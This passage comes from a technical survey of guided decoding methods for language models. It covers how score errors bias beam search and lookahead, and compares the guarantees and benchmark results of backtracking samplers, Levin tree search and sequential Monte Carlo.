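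A larger sample doesn't give worse results if score errors are independent and equally large for correct and wrong prefixes, but it can if the errors favour wrong prefixes. For example, if the errors of wrong prefixes are twice as large, the best of 90 wrong prefixes scores 4.9σ on average, while the best of 10 correct ones scores only 3.5σ.

### A maximum useful beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use selection bias to calculate how wide a beam should be. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is correct, that it is better than the others by Δ, and that all scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The highest wrong score exceeds the wrong candidates' true value by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The correct candidate's average score is higher than this only if

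Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), or equivalently n < 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

In their beam search, each of the k prefixes in the beam gets k continuations, so n = k². The maximum useful width is then the square root of the limit on n, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates | Maximum useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

The limit grows exponentially with the square of Δ/σ, so a modest improvement in the score allows a much wider beam.

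The formula's limit on beam width is very conservative. For small pools, the square-root approximation overestimates the average highest score among wrong candidates. At Δ/σ = 2, it allows only 7 wrong candidates, although the average highest score doesn't reach 2σ until there are about 27. The formula also requires the correct candidate to score highest, while a beam of width k keeps the top k. With Δ/σ = 2, a beam of width 4 keeps the correct candidate among 15 wrong ones 89% of the time, although the formula gives a width of 2. A wider beam also normally samples more correct candidates as well as more wrong ones. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their width is a lower limit on what is safe, but elsewhere they write that widening beyond it makes results worse.

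They tested beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. One version scored each prefix by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the base model, with lower perplexity giving a higher score. The other used a PRM. At width 1, the base model writes one response without selection. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

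| Base model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

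The PRM is clearly the better guide, but the experiment does not test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and inferred the useful widths from the accuracies. With the PRM, every model was most accurate at the largest width tested, so they did not find the point where widening stops helping. Running one subject with one random seed at width 4 took about a week on a single graphics processor, which made wider beams impractical.

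Random error also can't explain why Llama and Mistral got worse with perplexity. If the scores were pure noise, the search would choose among sampled continuations at random, which is equivalent to taking a single sample, and accuracy would stay at its width-1 level. If the declines are real, perplexity must systematically favour wrong continuations. But the declines may be partly due to chance, since the standard error for Llama at width 4 is 3.4 points.

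Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the gap between the top two scores before widening a beam. In one subject, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections made using perplexity. A small gap may mean that the score doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones, but it also occurs when the candidates are equally good. They also suggest comparing beam widths 1 and 2 on a small validation set, which is a more direct test.

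### Correcting the base model's own scores

*Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger failure in ordinary beam search, which ranks prefixes by log probability. With a beam width of 5, the Qwen-2.5-7B base model solved 8.8% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 54.6% for greedy decoding. A language model gives each possible token a number, its *logit*, and converts these numbers into probabilities. The paper interprets logits as estimates of future reward, and argues that beam search selects continuations whose estimates are too high because the training data rarely covered them.

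Their remedy trains the model on example solutions with an added loss term that rewards a high value of log Σ exp(logit) at each position. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same examples.

| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K, beam | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, beam | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7 | 87.3 | 41.4 | 56.0 |
| With the extra term | 87.9 | 86.7 | 60.4 | 53.4 |

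The extra term repaired beam search, but greedy decoding became slightly less accurate. The repaired beam search scored only 0.6 points higher on GSM8K and 4.4 points higher on MATH-500 than greedy decoding did after ordinary training.

The proposed explanation is doubtful. Adding the same positive constant to every logit raises log Σ exp(logit) but leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the model could satisfy the extra term without changing any score that beam search uses. The improvement must come from a less direct effect on training.

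### How the risk builds up over a response

Joo and Klabjan analyse random error in PRM-guided search over many steps. They model a prefix's score as its true value plus a bounded bias and an independent normal error. They assume that the bound on the bias and the standard deviation of the error shrink or stay the same as the response gets longer, because the outcome becomes clearer.

Suppose a step offers v viable and m non-viable candidates. Let G be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the random error, measured in standard deviations. For every number a, greedy guidance picks a non-viable candidate with probability at least

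Φ(a)^v · [1 − Φ(a + G)^m],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal error is below x.

The proof sets a cut-off that is *a* standard deviations above the highest error-free score of any viable candidate. With probability Φ(*a*)^*v*, every viable candidate's error is below *a*, so all their scores stay below the cut-off. A non-viable candidate exceeds the cut-off if its error is above *a* + *G*, and the expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of the *m* errors is that large. If both happen, a non-viable candidate has the highest score. The bound holds for every *a*, so we can choose the value that makes it largest.

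A beam of width k loses all its viable prefixes only if at least k non-viable candidates score above the cut-off. The expression in brackets then becomes the probability of at least k successes in m independent trials, each with success probability 1 − Φ(a + G). The table compares both bounds with the exact probability for one viable candidate with a lead of two standard deviations.

| Non-viable candidates | Width | Lower bound on failure | Exact probability of failure |
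|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 12% | 29% |
| 63 | 1 | 39% | 62% |
| 63 | 4 | 21% | 34% |

This risk recurs at every step. If each step has at least a 12% chance of losing the last viable prefix, a viable prefix remains after 20 steps at most about 7% of the time.

Joo and Klabjan also let the number of viable candidates vary. If each of N sampled continuations is viable with probability p, the sample contains none with probability (1 − p)^N. They warn that a larger sample is more likely to include a viable candidate but also adds non-viable ones that might score well by chance. With independent errors of equal size, the first effect is stronger. In the earlier example with p = 0.1, increasing the sample from 8 to 100 raises the chance of surviving a step from 44% to 92%, and the chance of surviving 20 steps from almost zero to about 18%.

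The theory depends heavily on what counts as viable. Joo and Klabjan count a prefix as viable if it can still lead to the right final answer. Since a model can retract its mistakes, nearly every unfinished prefix is viable by this definition, and the bound is zero until close to the length limit. The analysis is more realistic if "viable" means that the base model is likely to finish correctly. But a wrong choice can then be reversed, so the search can succeed more often than the product of the bounds allows.

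### When similar prefixes share an error

The bounds also assume independent errors, but a PRM that overrates one faulty argument will probably overrate its rewordings too. Suppose the 63 non-viable candidates in the earlier case are all rewordings of one argument and share a single score error.

| Width | Failure with independent errors | Failure with one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 8% |
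| 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 32 | 2% | 8% |

If all 63 rewordings of the wrong argument share the same score error, the argument has only one chance of scoring high by luck, so greedy guidance fails less often. But if that score is high enough, all 63 outrank the viable prefix, and widening the beam up to 63 places doesn't help.

Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the beam as a group instead of ranking prefixes one by one. They measure how similar two prefixes are from the PRM's internal representations of them, on a scale from 0 to 1, where every prefix has a similarity of 1 with itself. For a beam of width k, they look for the k prefixes with the highest value of

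total score − B · √(sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs, including each prefix with itself).

Four identical prefixes have a penalty of 4B, while four completely dissimilar ones have a penalty of 2B.

For example, a beam of width 2 has to keep two of three prefixes. P scores 0.90, its rewording P′ scores 0.88, and a different approach, Q, scores 0.75. The similarity is 0.95 between P and P′ and 0.10 between P and Q. With B = 0.5, the pair P and P′ has a value of 1.78 − 0.5√3.9 = 0.79, and the pair P and Q has a value of 1.65 − 0.5√2.2 = 0.91. The rule therefore keeps P and Q, whereas ordinary beam search keeps P and P′.

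Suppose the PRM's error varies smoothly, so that similar prefixes have similar errors, and B limits its overall size (its norm in the function space defined by the similarity measure). Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty then equals the largest possible total error of the chosen group. The rule therefore picks the group with the highest worst-case total true value, which is why they call it *maximin* search.

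Suppose a beam of width k contains only non-viable prefixes. Its lowest-scored prefix has a similarity of at least α to each of the others, and the best viable candidate has a similarity of at most β to each of those others. The rule would reject this beam if the candidate's score is less than B(α − β)(k − 1)/k below that of the lowest-scored prefix, because swapping the two would improve the objective. With k = 4, B = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, this limit is 0.26. The failed beam is then not the rule's best choice, but the best choice may still contain no viable prefix.

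B is unknown in practice, so Joo and Klabjan estimate it from how much the PRM's step scores vary within a response, a method they describe as a heuristic. They also solve the selection problem only approximately, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to their experiments.

### Results for maximin search

Joo and Klabjan compared maximin search with ordinary PRM beam search and best-of-N, using a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and either 16 or 64 parallel responses. Both beam searches kept a quarter of the responses and sampled four continuations of each. Each cell gives the percentage solved with 16 and then with 64 responses.

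| Base model and problems | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3 / 88.4 | 87.4 / 87.5 | 88.9 / 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2 / 76.8 | 72.4 / 76.6 | 76.8 / 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 8.9 / 15.6 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 15.6 / 17.8 | 13.3 / 17.8 | 15.6 / 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3 / 89.6 | 88.9 / 91.4 | 89.8 / 91.2 |
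| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4 / 65.8 | 63.2 / 66.4 | 63.8 / 70.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 6.7 / 5.6 | 4.4 / 7.8 | 8.9 / 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 2.2 / 3.3 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 2.2 / 7.8 |

Ordinary PRM beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine of the sixteen comparisons and better in five. Maximin search matched or beat best-of-N in all sixteen, and it added less than 1% to the running time of PRM beam search.

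The paper reports an average relative improvement of 17–35% over PRM beam search. This average depends heavily on AIME, which has only 30 problems per year. With 16 responses, Phi-3.5-mini's score on AIME 2024 rises from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is a 102% relative gain but only 1.3 more problems solved per run. On GSM8K and MATH-500 alone, the average relative gain is about 2.5%. The text also doesn't match the results table. For Phi-3.5-mini on AIME 2024 with 64 responses, the text reports an increase from 6.7% to 13.3%, while the table lists 7.8% and 8.9%.

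A further test added random noise to the PRM scores on 100 problems from MATH-500. With noise of standard deviation 1, PRM beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. The paper gives the noise-free accuracy of PRM beam search as 76% in one place and 71% in another. Only 71% fits the reported losses, since 62 and 59 correct answers are 12.7% and 16.9% below 71. For maximin search, the losses fit a starting accuracy of 74%, not the 79% in the text. Maximin search still appears less sensitive to noise, but without noise it solves only about three more problems than PRM beam search.

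Results on the same 100 problems depended on the size of the penalty. Maximin search solved 71% with B fixed at 0.03 and 78% at 0.1. Too large a penalty favours variety over quality, and larger fixed values did slightly worse, with 77% solved at 0.3 and 74% at 1.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Selection bias can also make a deeper search worse, an effect called *lookahead pathology*. Researchers first found it in two-player games, where a program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches and works back to choose its next move. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random.

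Bulitko et al. (2003), in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, showed that the effect also occurs without an opponent, in searches that look a limited distance ahead, commit to a step and then search again. Greedy guidance with lookahead works this way.

Suppose a decoder must choose between A and B, each with eight continuations. A has one good continuation and seven very bad ones. B has eight equally good continuations, each worse than A's best by one standard deviation of the score error. If the decoder scores A and B directly, with each score equal to the value of the best completion plus random error, it correctly chooses A 76% of the time. If it looks one step further and judges each by its highest-scored continuation, it chooses A only 36% of the time, because B has eight chances to get an overly high score and A effectively has one.

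Luštrek (2005), in *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, found the same cause in a tree constructed by Bulitko and colleagues. Looking two steps ahead instead of one raised the chance of a wrong choice from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the heuristic was admissible and consistent. The better first step led to one good ending and one clearly worse ending, while the other led to two endings of nearly equal cost. When Luštrek improved the better step's weaker ending, the error from looking two steps ahead fell to 42.6%, and the deeper search helped again.

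Lookahead is safer when scores become more accurate closer to the end. In the example with A and B, if the errors one step further on are a third as large, the decoder chooses A 91% of the time. Halving the errors is not enough, because the decoder then chooses A only 69% of the time. Similarity between siblings also helps. If B's eight continuations share a single error, they have only one chance of a lucky score, and the decoder is back to choosing A 76% of the time. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, note that correlation between siblings was enough to remove the effect from models of two-player games. According to their summary, the later paper *When is it better not to look ahead?* by Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that the effect was strongest when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value and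 the evaluator uses few distinct values.

Luštrek found that in random trees, a consistent heuristic made the effect less likely, while admissibility helped only in some cases. He also points out that a complete search such as A* avoids the problem if its heuristic meets the usual conditions, because it still finds the best path.

The effect also occurs outside artificial trees. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko tested route-finding on maps from a computer game, searching one to ten moves ahead. In 93% of 1,000 problems, at least one increase in depth made the route longer. But looking further ahead turned a good move into a bad one in only 3.9% of the individual positions they tested. Much of the problem came from following the chosen path to its end before searching again. When the program searched after every move, the share of affected problems fell to 40%. A decoder that looks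 several steps ahead and commits to the whole block could have the same problem.

Luštrek and Bulitko also identify selection bias as a cause. Their heuristic never overestimated the remaining distance, so the position with the lowest estimate was often the one with the largest error. When they reversed the errors, so that the heuristic overestimated each distance by as much as it had underestimated it before, the routes became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. They could construct this heuristic only because they already knew the true distances.

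In decoding, this heuristic corresponds to a score that is never too high, whereas A* needs one that is never too low. Scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low when a search commits to each step. Using the best reward among several sampled completions as the score avoids this problem, provided the decoder can check the rewards exactly, because the decoder can return the completion that earned that reward if the search finds nothing better.

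## Methods whose guarantees tolerate a wrong score

In greedy guidance and beam search, an error in the score can permanently eliminate the best response. Other methods are designed so that a wrong score mainly increases running time. One samples responses step by step but sometimes deletes the latest step. Another, Levin tree search, ranks prefixes by the base model's own probabilities and needs no score. Neither is guaranteed to find the response with the highest reward. The first is meant to draw a fair sample of good responses, and the second to find any response that a checker accepts.

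### How small errors build up in step-by-step sampling

The step-by-step sampler from the section on average continuations picks the next step a with probability proportional to π(a | p) · V(pa), where V is a learned estimate of W, the average weight of a prefix's completions. If V equals W, the sampler produces every response with the correct probability. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of what happens when V is slightly wrong.

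In one example, the base model writes H letters, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a response is correct if it contains no *c*. The sampler should therefore write *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose V is exact except that it is 10% too high for every prefix ending in *a*. The sampler still avoids *c*, but it picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The table shows the effect on whole responses, with the total variation distance from the correct distribution in the last column.

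| Length H | Average number of a's | Correct number | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 0.98 |

The distance grows roughly with the error times √H until it approaches 1. Every response is still correct, so the error does no harm if one correct response is enough, but it matters if the samples are supposed to represent the variety of correct responses.

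In the other example, the error also lowers the reward. The base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and the temperature is 1/H, so a response has weight e^(number of 1s). A correct sampler writes 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. Suppose V is one step late, giving each prefix the exact value of its parent. All the children of a prefix then have the same score, so the sampler writes 1 half the time, like the unguided base model. The average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73, although V is always within a factor of 2 of the true value.

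The late score still shows whether the step before the latest one was good. The sampler has already committed to that step, so it can use this information only if it can go back.

### A random walk that can delete steps

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), walks up and down the tree of prefixes. At prefix p, it gives the parent a weight of V(p) and each child pa a weight of π(a | p) · V(pa). With probability 1/2, it moves to one of these neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Otherwise it stays at p, so that the walk settles into a fixed long-run distribution.

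The example is a tree with two first steps, J and K. J leads to ending J1 or J2, and K leads to K1 or K2. The base model makes every choice with equal probability. Only J2 is wrong, so a correct sampler returns J1, K1 and K2 a third of the time each. The learned score is badly wrong. It is 0.9 for J, whose endings average 0.5, and 0.6 for K, whose endings average 1. The moves in the table exclude the times when the walk stays put.

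| Position | Chance of moving back | Chance of moving on | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | – | J 60%, K 40% | 25% |
| J | 64% | J1 36%, J2 0% | 23.3% |
| K | 37.5% | K1 31.25%, K2 31.25% | 26.7% |
| J1, K1 and K2 | 100% | – | 8.3% each |

The step-by-step sampler would choose J 60% of the time and so return J1 far too often. VGB also enters J too often, but J's inflated score makes the walk return to the root more often too. The two effects cancel exactly, so the walk spends equal time at the three correct responses.

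The cancellation works in any tree. In the long run, the walk moves from p to its parent at a rate proportional to π(p) · V(p), and from the parent to p at the same rate. Changing V(p) changes both rates equally. This affects how long the walk spends at unfinished prefixes, but the time it spends at each finished response y stays proportional to π(y) · w(y), where w(y) is the response's exact weight. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random processes that can rewind to earlier states.

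A wrong score still slows the walk down. If V(J) were 0.001, the walk would eventually visit J1 as often as it should, but that would take thousands of moves because it would rarely enter J. If V(J) were 0, the walk would never reach J1.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 in the same paper limits this delay. It assumes that V is within a factor κ of W at every unfinished prefix and that the weights of finished responses are exact. Ignoring logarithmic factors in H and κ, VGB then needs about

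H² · κ⁴ · log(1/δ)

moves for its distribution over finished responses to come within a total variation distance δ of the correct one. When the walk stops, it is at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8κH). It may therefore take about H runs to get one, which makes the total proportional to H³. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk linger at finished responses reduces this to H². Each move also requires a score for every possible next token, or a sampling procedure that avoids listing them all.

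The error factor κ affects only the running time. If the score is wrong by up to a factor of 2, the method needs 16 times as many moves, but δ can still be as small as we like. In step-by-step sampling, the same error can distort a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's length.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with a version of VGB for continuous data, which alternates between removing noise and adding it back. Larger score errors slowed the process but left its final accuracy about the same.

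A learned score may not stay within a factor κ at every prefix, so Theorem 4.2 uses an average condition instead: at every length, the averages of V/W and W/V over the target distribution must both be at most κ. It also drops the assumption of exact weights for finished responses. The guarantee is weaker in return. After about H⁵ · κ⁶/δ⁴ moves, VGB gives most responses at least

δ/(48Hκ²)

times their correct probability. The exceptions together make up at most a share δ of the target distribution.

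With H = 100, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, this fraction is about 1 in 58,000, so a typical good response may be about 58,000 times rarer than it should be. A decoder with a checker could draw a very large number of samples and keep a correct one. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that the amount of computation grows polynomially with length. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to make the powers of H small.

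### Why the usual measures of error are not enough

Both theorems measure error as a ratio, but a score trained by regression usually comes with a bound on the difference between V and W. Even a small bound on the difference can be useless, as another example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows. Suppose a response is a string of 100 binary digits, the base model picks each digit at random, and exactly one string is correct. A correct prefix with h digits has an average-completion value of 2^(h−100), and every other prefix has a value of 0.

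Let the learned score be 0 for every prefix of up to 50 digits and exact for longer ones, including finished responses. Its largest error is at the correct 50-digit prefix, whose true value is 2^−50, so the error never exceeds 10^−15. But the score is 0 until the search has the first 51 digits right, so any method has to try about 2^50 prefixes before it gets any guidance. A bound on the ratio between the score and the true value rules this score out, because 0 is not within any factor of a positive number.

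An error of 2^−50 is far larger than the base model's success rate here, which is only 2^−100. Suppose instead that V and W never differ by more than ε times the base model's success rate on the prompt. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if ε times that rate is added to every score, the raised scores satisfy the condition of Theorem 4.2 with κ = 1 + 2ε. The raised scores are never too low, which is also what admissibility requires. This correction requires knowing the base model's success rate on the prompt, which is hard to estimate when successes are rare.

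A small average error over the base model's own text is not enough for a guarantee either, although training on rollouts controls errors mainly on that text. In another example, with 100 digits, a single response holds about half of the target distribution, but the base model generates it with probability 2^−100. The score is no higher for that response than for the others. The ratio of true value to score, averaged over the base model's text, differs from 1 by only 2^−50. A sampler that uses only the base model and this score cannot identify the response it is missing.

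A small mean squared error in log V is also not enough, even when the error is averaged over both the base model's text and the target distribution. A score can overestimate V by an exponentially large factor on some very rare prefixes, yet these add little to the average because the error is measured on a log scale. This result applies to methods that cannot check the true outcome reward.

### Backtracking in experiments

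The theorems do not cover the version of VGB that Rohatgi and colleagues tested, which stops at the first finished response it reaches. Stopping there saves time but changes the distribution of responses. In the tree with J and K, this version would return J1 46% of the time, compared with 60% for step-by-step sampling and 33% for a correct sampler.

Their main test used balanced strings of round and square brackets. They trained a small language model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then had it complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. They trained a score on 10,000 of the model's completions and drew 3,000 samples with each method. A step in the table is one move of the walk, forward or back, for both versions of VGB, and one generated token, including tokens in discarded candidates, for the other methods.

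| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Greedy guidance, 8 candidates | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Greedy guidance, 32 candidates | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Greedy guidance with 8 candidates was slightly more accurate than VGB and used about a third as many steps, so it is the better choice if one correct response is enough. But it found only 18 different correct responses, compared with VGB's 137. The momentum version of VGB, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, used much less computation than VGB, and its responses were almost as varied. In a separate test, though, its samples matched the correct distribution no better than those of step-by-step sampling.

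That test used 12 starting strings and exact rewards for finished responses. Error was measured by how far the positions of opening brackets differed from those in correct samples. VGB had a lower error than step-by-step sampling for all 12 strings, with an average of 0.25 compared with 0.39. VGB used 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for drawing whole responses from the base model until one is correct, which gives a perfect sample. Backtracking therefore saved only about a third of the work of an exact method on these short strings. The saving should be larger for long responses, where the base model almost never succeeds by chance.

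In one task, the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B had to write a test for a short Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods were about equal in the types of object their tests contained and in the number of distinct tests. Backtracking improved accuracy only when the score used features averaged over the whole response, not when it used features of the last token alone.

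The advantage was clearer in an artificial task where a trained score tends to lag by one step, as in the example with 0s and 1s. VGB found correct responses faster than step-by-step sampling with restarts, and its lead grew as responses got longer.

### Levin tree search

VGB needs a score that is not too far off. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, prove a bound on search effort that involves no score. Their Levin tree search is a best-first search for any solution that a checker recognises. It always expands the prefix with the lowest

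cost(p) = d(p)/π(p),

where π(p) is the probability of p under the base model and d(p) is the number of prefixes on the path from the root to p, counting both ends. The theorem is that the search reaches a solution after at most d(y)/π(y) expansions, for any solution y in the tree.

To prove it, note that each further step increases d and cannot increase π, so the cost rises along every path. The search therefore takes prefixes in order of cost, and the first solution it takes is the cheapest one. Let c be the cost of that solution. Every prefix the search has taken by then costs at most c. These prefixes form a tree. Call a prefix in it a tip if the search has taken none of its children. Each prefix in the tree lies on the path to some tip t, and that path contains d(t) prefixes. Hence

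number of expansions ≤ Σ d(t) ≤ Σ c · π(t) ≤ c,

where the sums run over the tips. The middle inequality holds because d(t)/π(t) ≤ c. The last one holds because no tip extends another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

For example, suppose the base model starts with X, a wrong approach, with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2. Every prefix after X has two equally likely continuations, and Y leads to the solution Y1 with probability 0.9.

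| Order | Prefix | d | π | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | X | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 and 4 | Both continuations of X | 3 | 0.4 each | 7.5 each |
| 5 | Y | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 6 | Y1 | 3 | 0.18 | 16.7 |

The search finds Y1 on its sixth expansion, within the theorem's bound of 16. The next prefixes after X would each have a cost of 20, so the search never expands them.

Ranking by probability alone has no such guarantee. Suppose the base model starts an endless passage with probability ½, and every later token in the passage is certain. Every prefix of this passage then has probability ½, so the search would extend it forever and never reach a solution with probability ¼. A language model that repeats the same phrase with near certainty comes close to this case. Under Levin's rule, the cost of the passage rises by 2 with each token, so the search soon switches to other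 prefixes.

The bound is about the same as the expected number of steps needed to find y by repeated sampling, because drawing y takes 1/π(y) attempts on average and each attempt takes about d(y) steps. Levin tree search has the advantage when there is a single solution, since it never repeats work, but sampling can be far better when there are many. Suppose a problem has 1,000 correct solutions of 100 steps, each with probability one in a million. Levin's bound depends on only one of these solutions, so it is about 100 million expansions. A sampler succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, or 100,000 steps. A correct response can often be worded in many ways, so sampling will often be the better choice in decoding.

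The bound can hardly be improved without further information. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, prove that for any set of probabilities and any search algorithm, some trees require almost that many expansions. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) calculates the lower limit for a binary tree with equal probabilities. For a solution at depth 10, the limit is about 930 expansions in a tree of only about 1,000 nodes.

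### Adding a learned heuristic

Orseau and Lelis's policy-guided heuristic search uses a score without relying on it. It multiplies the cost of each prefix by a factor η(p), which is at least 1:

cost(p) = η(p) · d(p)/π(p).

Ideally, η(p) is the ratio of the cost of the lowest-cost solution below p to the cost of p itself. In the example, the ideal factor for Y is 16.7/10 = 1.67, and the ideal factor for X is infinite because X leads to no solution. Even a rough estimate helps. If the heuristic gives the two continuations of X a factor of 4, which raises their costs to 30 each, the search reaches Y1 in four expansions instead of six.

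With a small change, the earlier proof shows that the number of nodes the search expands is at most the highest cost on the path to the solution it returns. If the heuristic wrongly gives Y a factor of 5, Y costs 50 and the bound rises from 16 to 50, but the search still finds Y1. Errors on other paths cannot raise the bound, because η is never below 1. If η never overestimates and equals 1 at every solution, the bound is at least as good as Levin's. Orseau and Lelis call such a heuristic admissible, by analogy with A*.

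The most successful version, PHS*, estimates how many steps remain and assumes the prefix's probability will keep falling at the same rate. If a prefix has 10 steps, a probability of 0.01 and an estimated 10 steps to go, PHS* predicts a final probability of 0.0001. This estimate may be too low, so PHS* has no admissibility guarantee.

They tested it on three kinds of puzzle, using neural networks that learned the probabilities and the heuristic from puzzles the search had already solved. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. In the Witness puzzles, the player draws a line that separates colours. The third is a five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle. The table shows how many of 1,000 test puzzles each method solved.

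| Method | Guidance | Sokoban | Witness | Sliding tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy best-first search | Heuristic only | 914 | 290 | 0 |
| Weighted A*, W = 1.5 | Path length and heuristic | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Levin tree search | Path length and probabilities | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| PHS* | All three | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Greedy best-first search ranks states by the learned heuristic alone, as best-first decoding does with a PRM, and it did worst overall. Levin tree search failed on most of the sliding-tile puzzles because its guaranteed bound, d/π, is too large to help when every solution has a tiny probability.

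This is also the main difficulty in decoding. If each of 100 tokens has probability 0.9, the bound is about 3.8 million expansions. The theorems also bound only the work needed to find something a checker accepts. Levin tree search returns the solution with the lowest d/π, which favours short, probable text, so it may miss much better solutions. If a learned model replaces the checker, the search can stop at the first response the model wrongly accepts.

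### Particle methods

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a form of particle filtering, which A*-Decoding uses as a baseline. It keeps N prefixes, called particles, and extends each prefix p by one step a from the base model. It gives each new prefix pa a weight of V(pa)/V(p), then draws N of the new prefixes with replacement, in proportion to their weights. If four particles have weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the next group contains on average two copies of the first particle and one of the second. Unlike beam search, SMC gives low-scored prefixes some chance of being kept, but it cannot return to those it drops.

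Using a learned V in this way is often called twisted SMC, and V is called the twist. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the average weight W is the best twist because it minimises the variance of the weights. Another twist makes the weights noisier but doesn't change the target. The sample is therefore correct even if the score is wrong, as long as finished responses have exact weights and the number of particles is unlimited, but it may be incorrect when that number is limited. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* found that SMC's samples stayed distorted when the score was badly wrong, while the version of VGB recovered the right proportions.

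Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove how many particles are enough. Let C be the most by which the target distribution multiplies the base model's probability of any step. If the score meets the average condition of Theorem 4.2 and finished responses have exact weights, the total variation distance from the target is at most

H · κ · √(C/N).

With H = 100, κ = 1.1 and C = 2, reaching a distance of 0.1 requires about 2.4 million particles. This result is stronger than Theorem 4.2, which guarantees only that good responses don't become too rare. SMC can also extend all its particles at once, whereas VGB must make its moves one at a time.

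Golowich and colleagues also show that even with a perfect score, SMC needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H, because the particles compete for places, while step-by-step sampling is exact with a single particle. They propose a version of SMC that removes this weakness by accepting or rejecting each extension separately. But if scores can be wrong by a constant factor of about 20, any particle method that chooses survivors without using later scores needs a number of particles that grows at least roughly as fast as log H/log log H.

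Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure error by how far a prefix's score is from the average of its children's scores under the base model (the average condition in the section on consistency). They prove that the computation SMC needs grows polynomially with the length H if this error is at most proportional to 1/H, and that larger errors can make the computation exponential for any method. The threshold makes sense because one-step errors multiply. Over 100 steps, errors of 1% can compound to a factor of 2.7, and errors of 10% to a factor of nearly 14,000.

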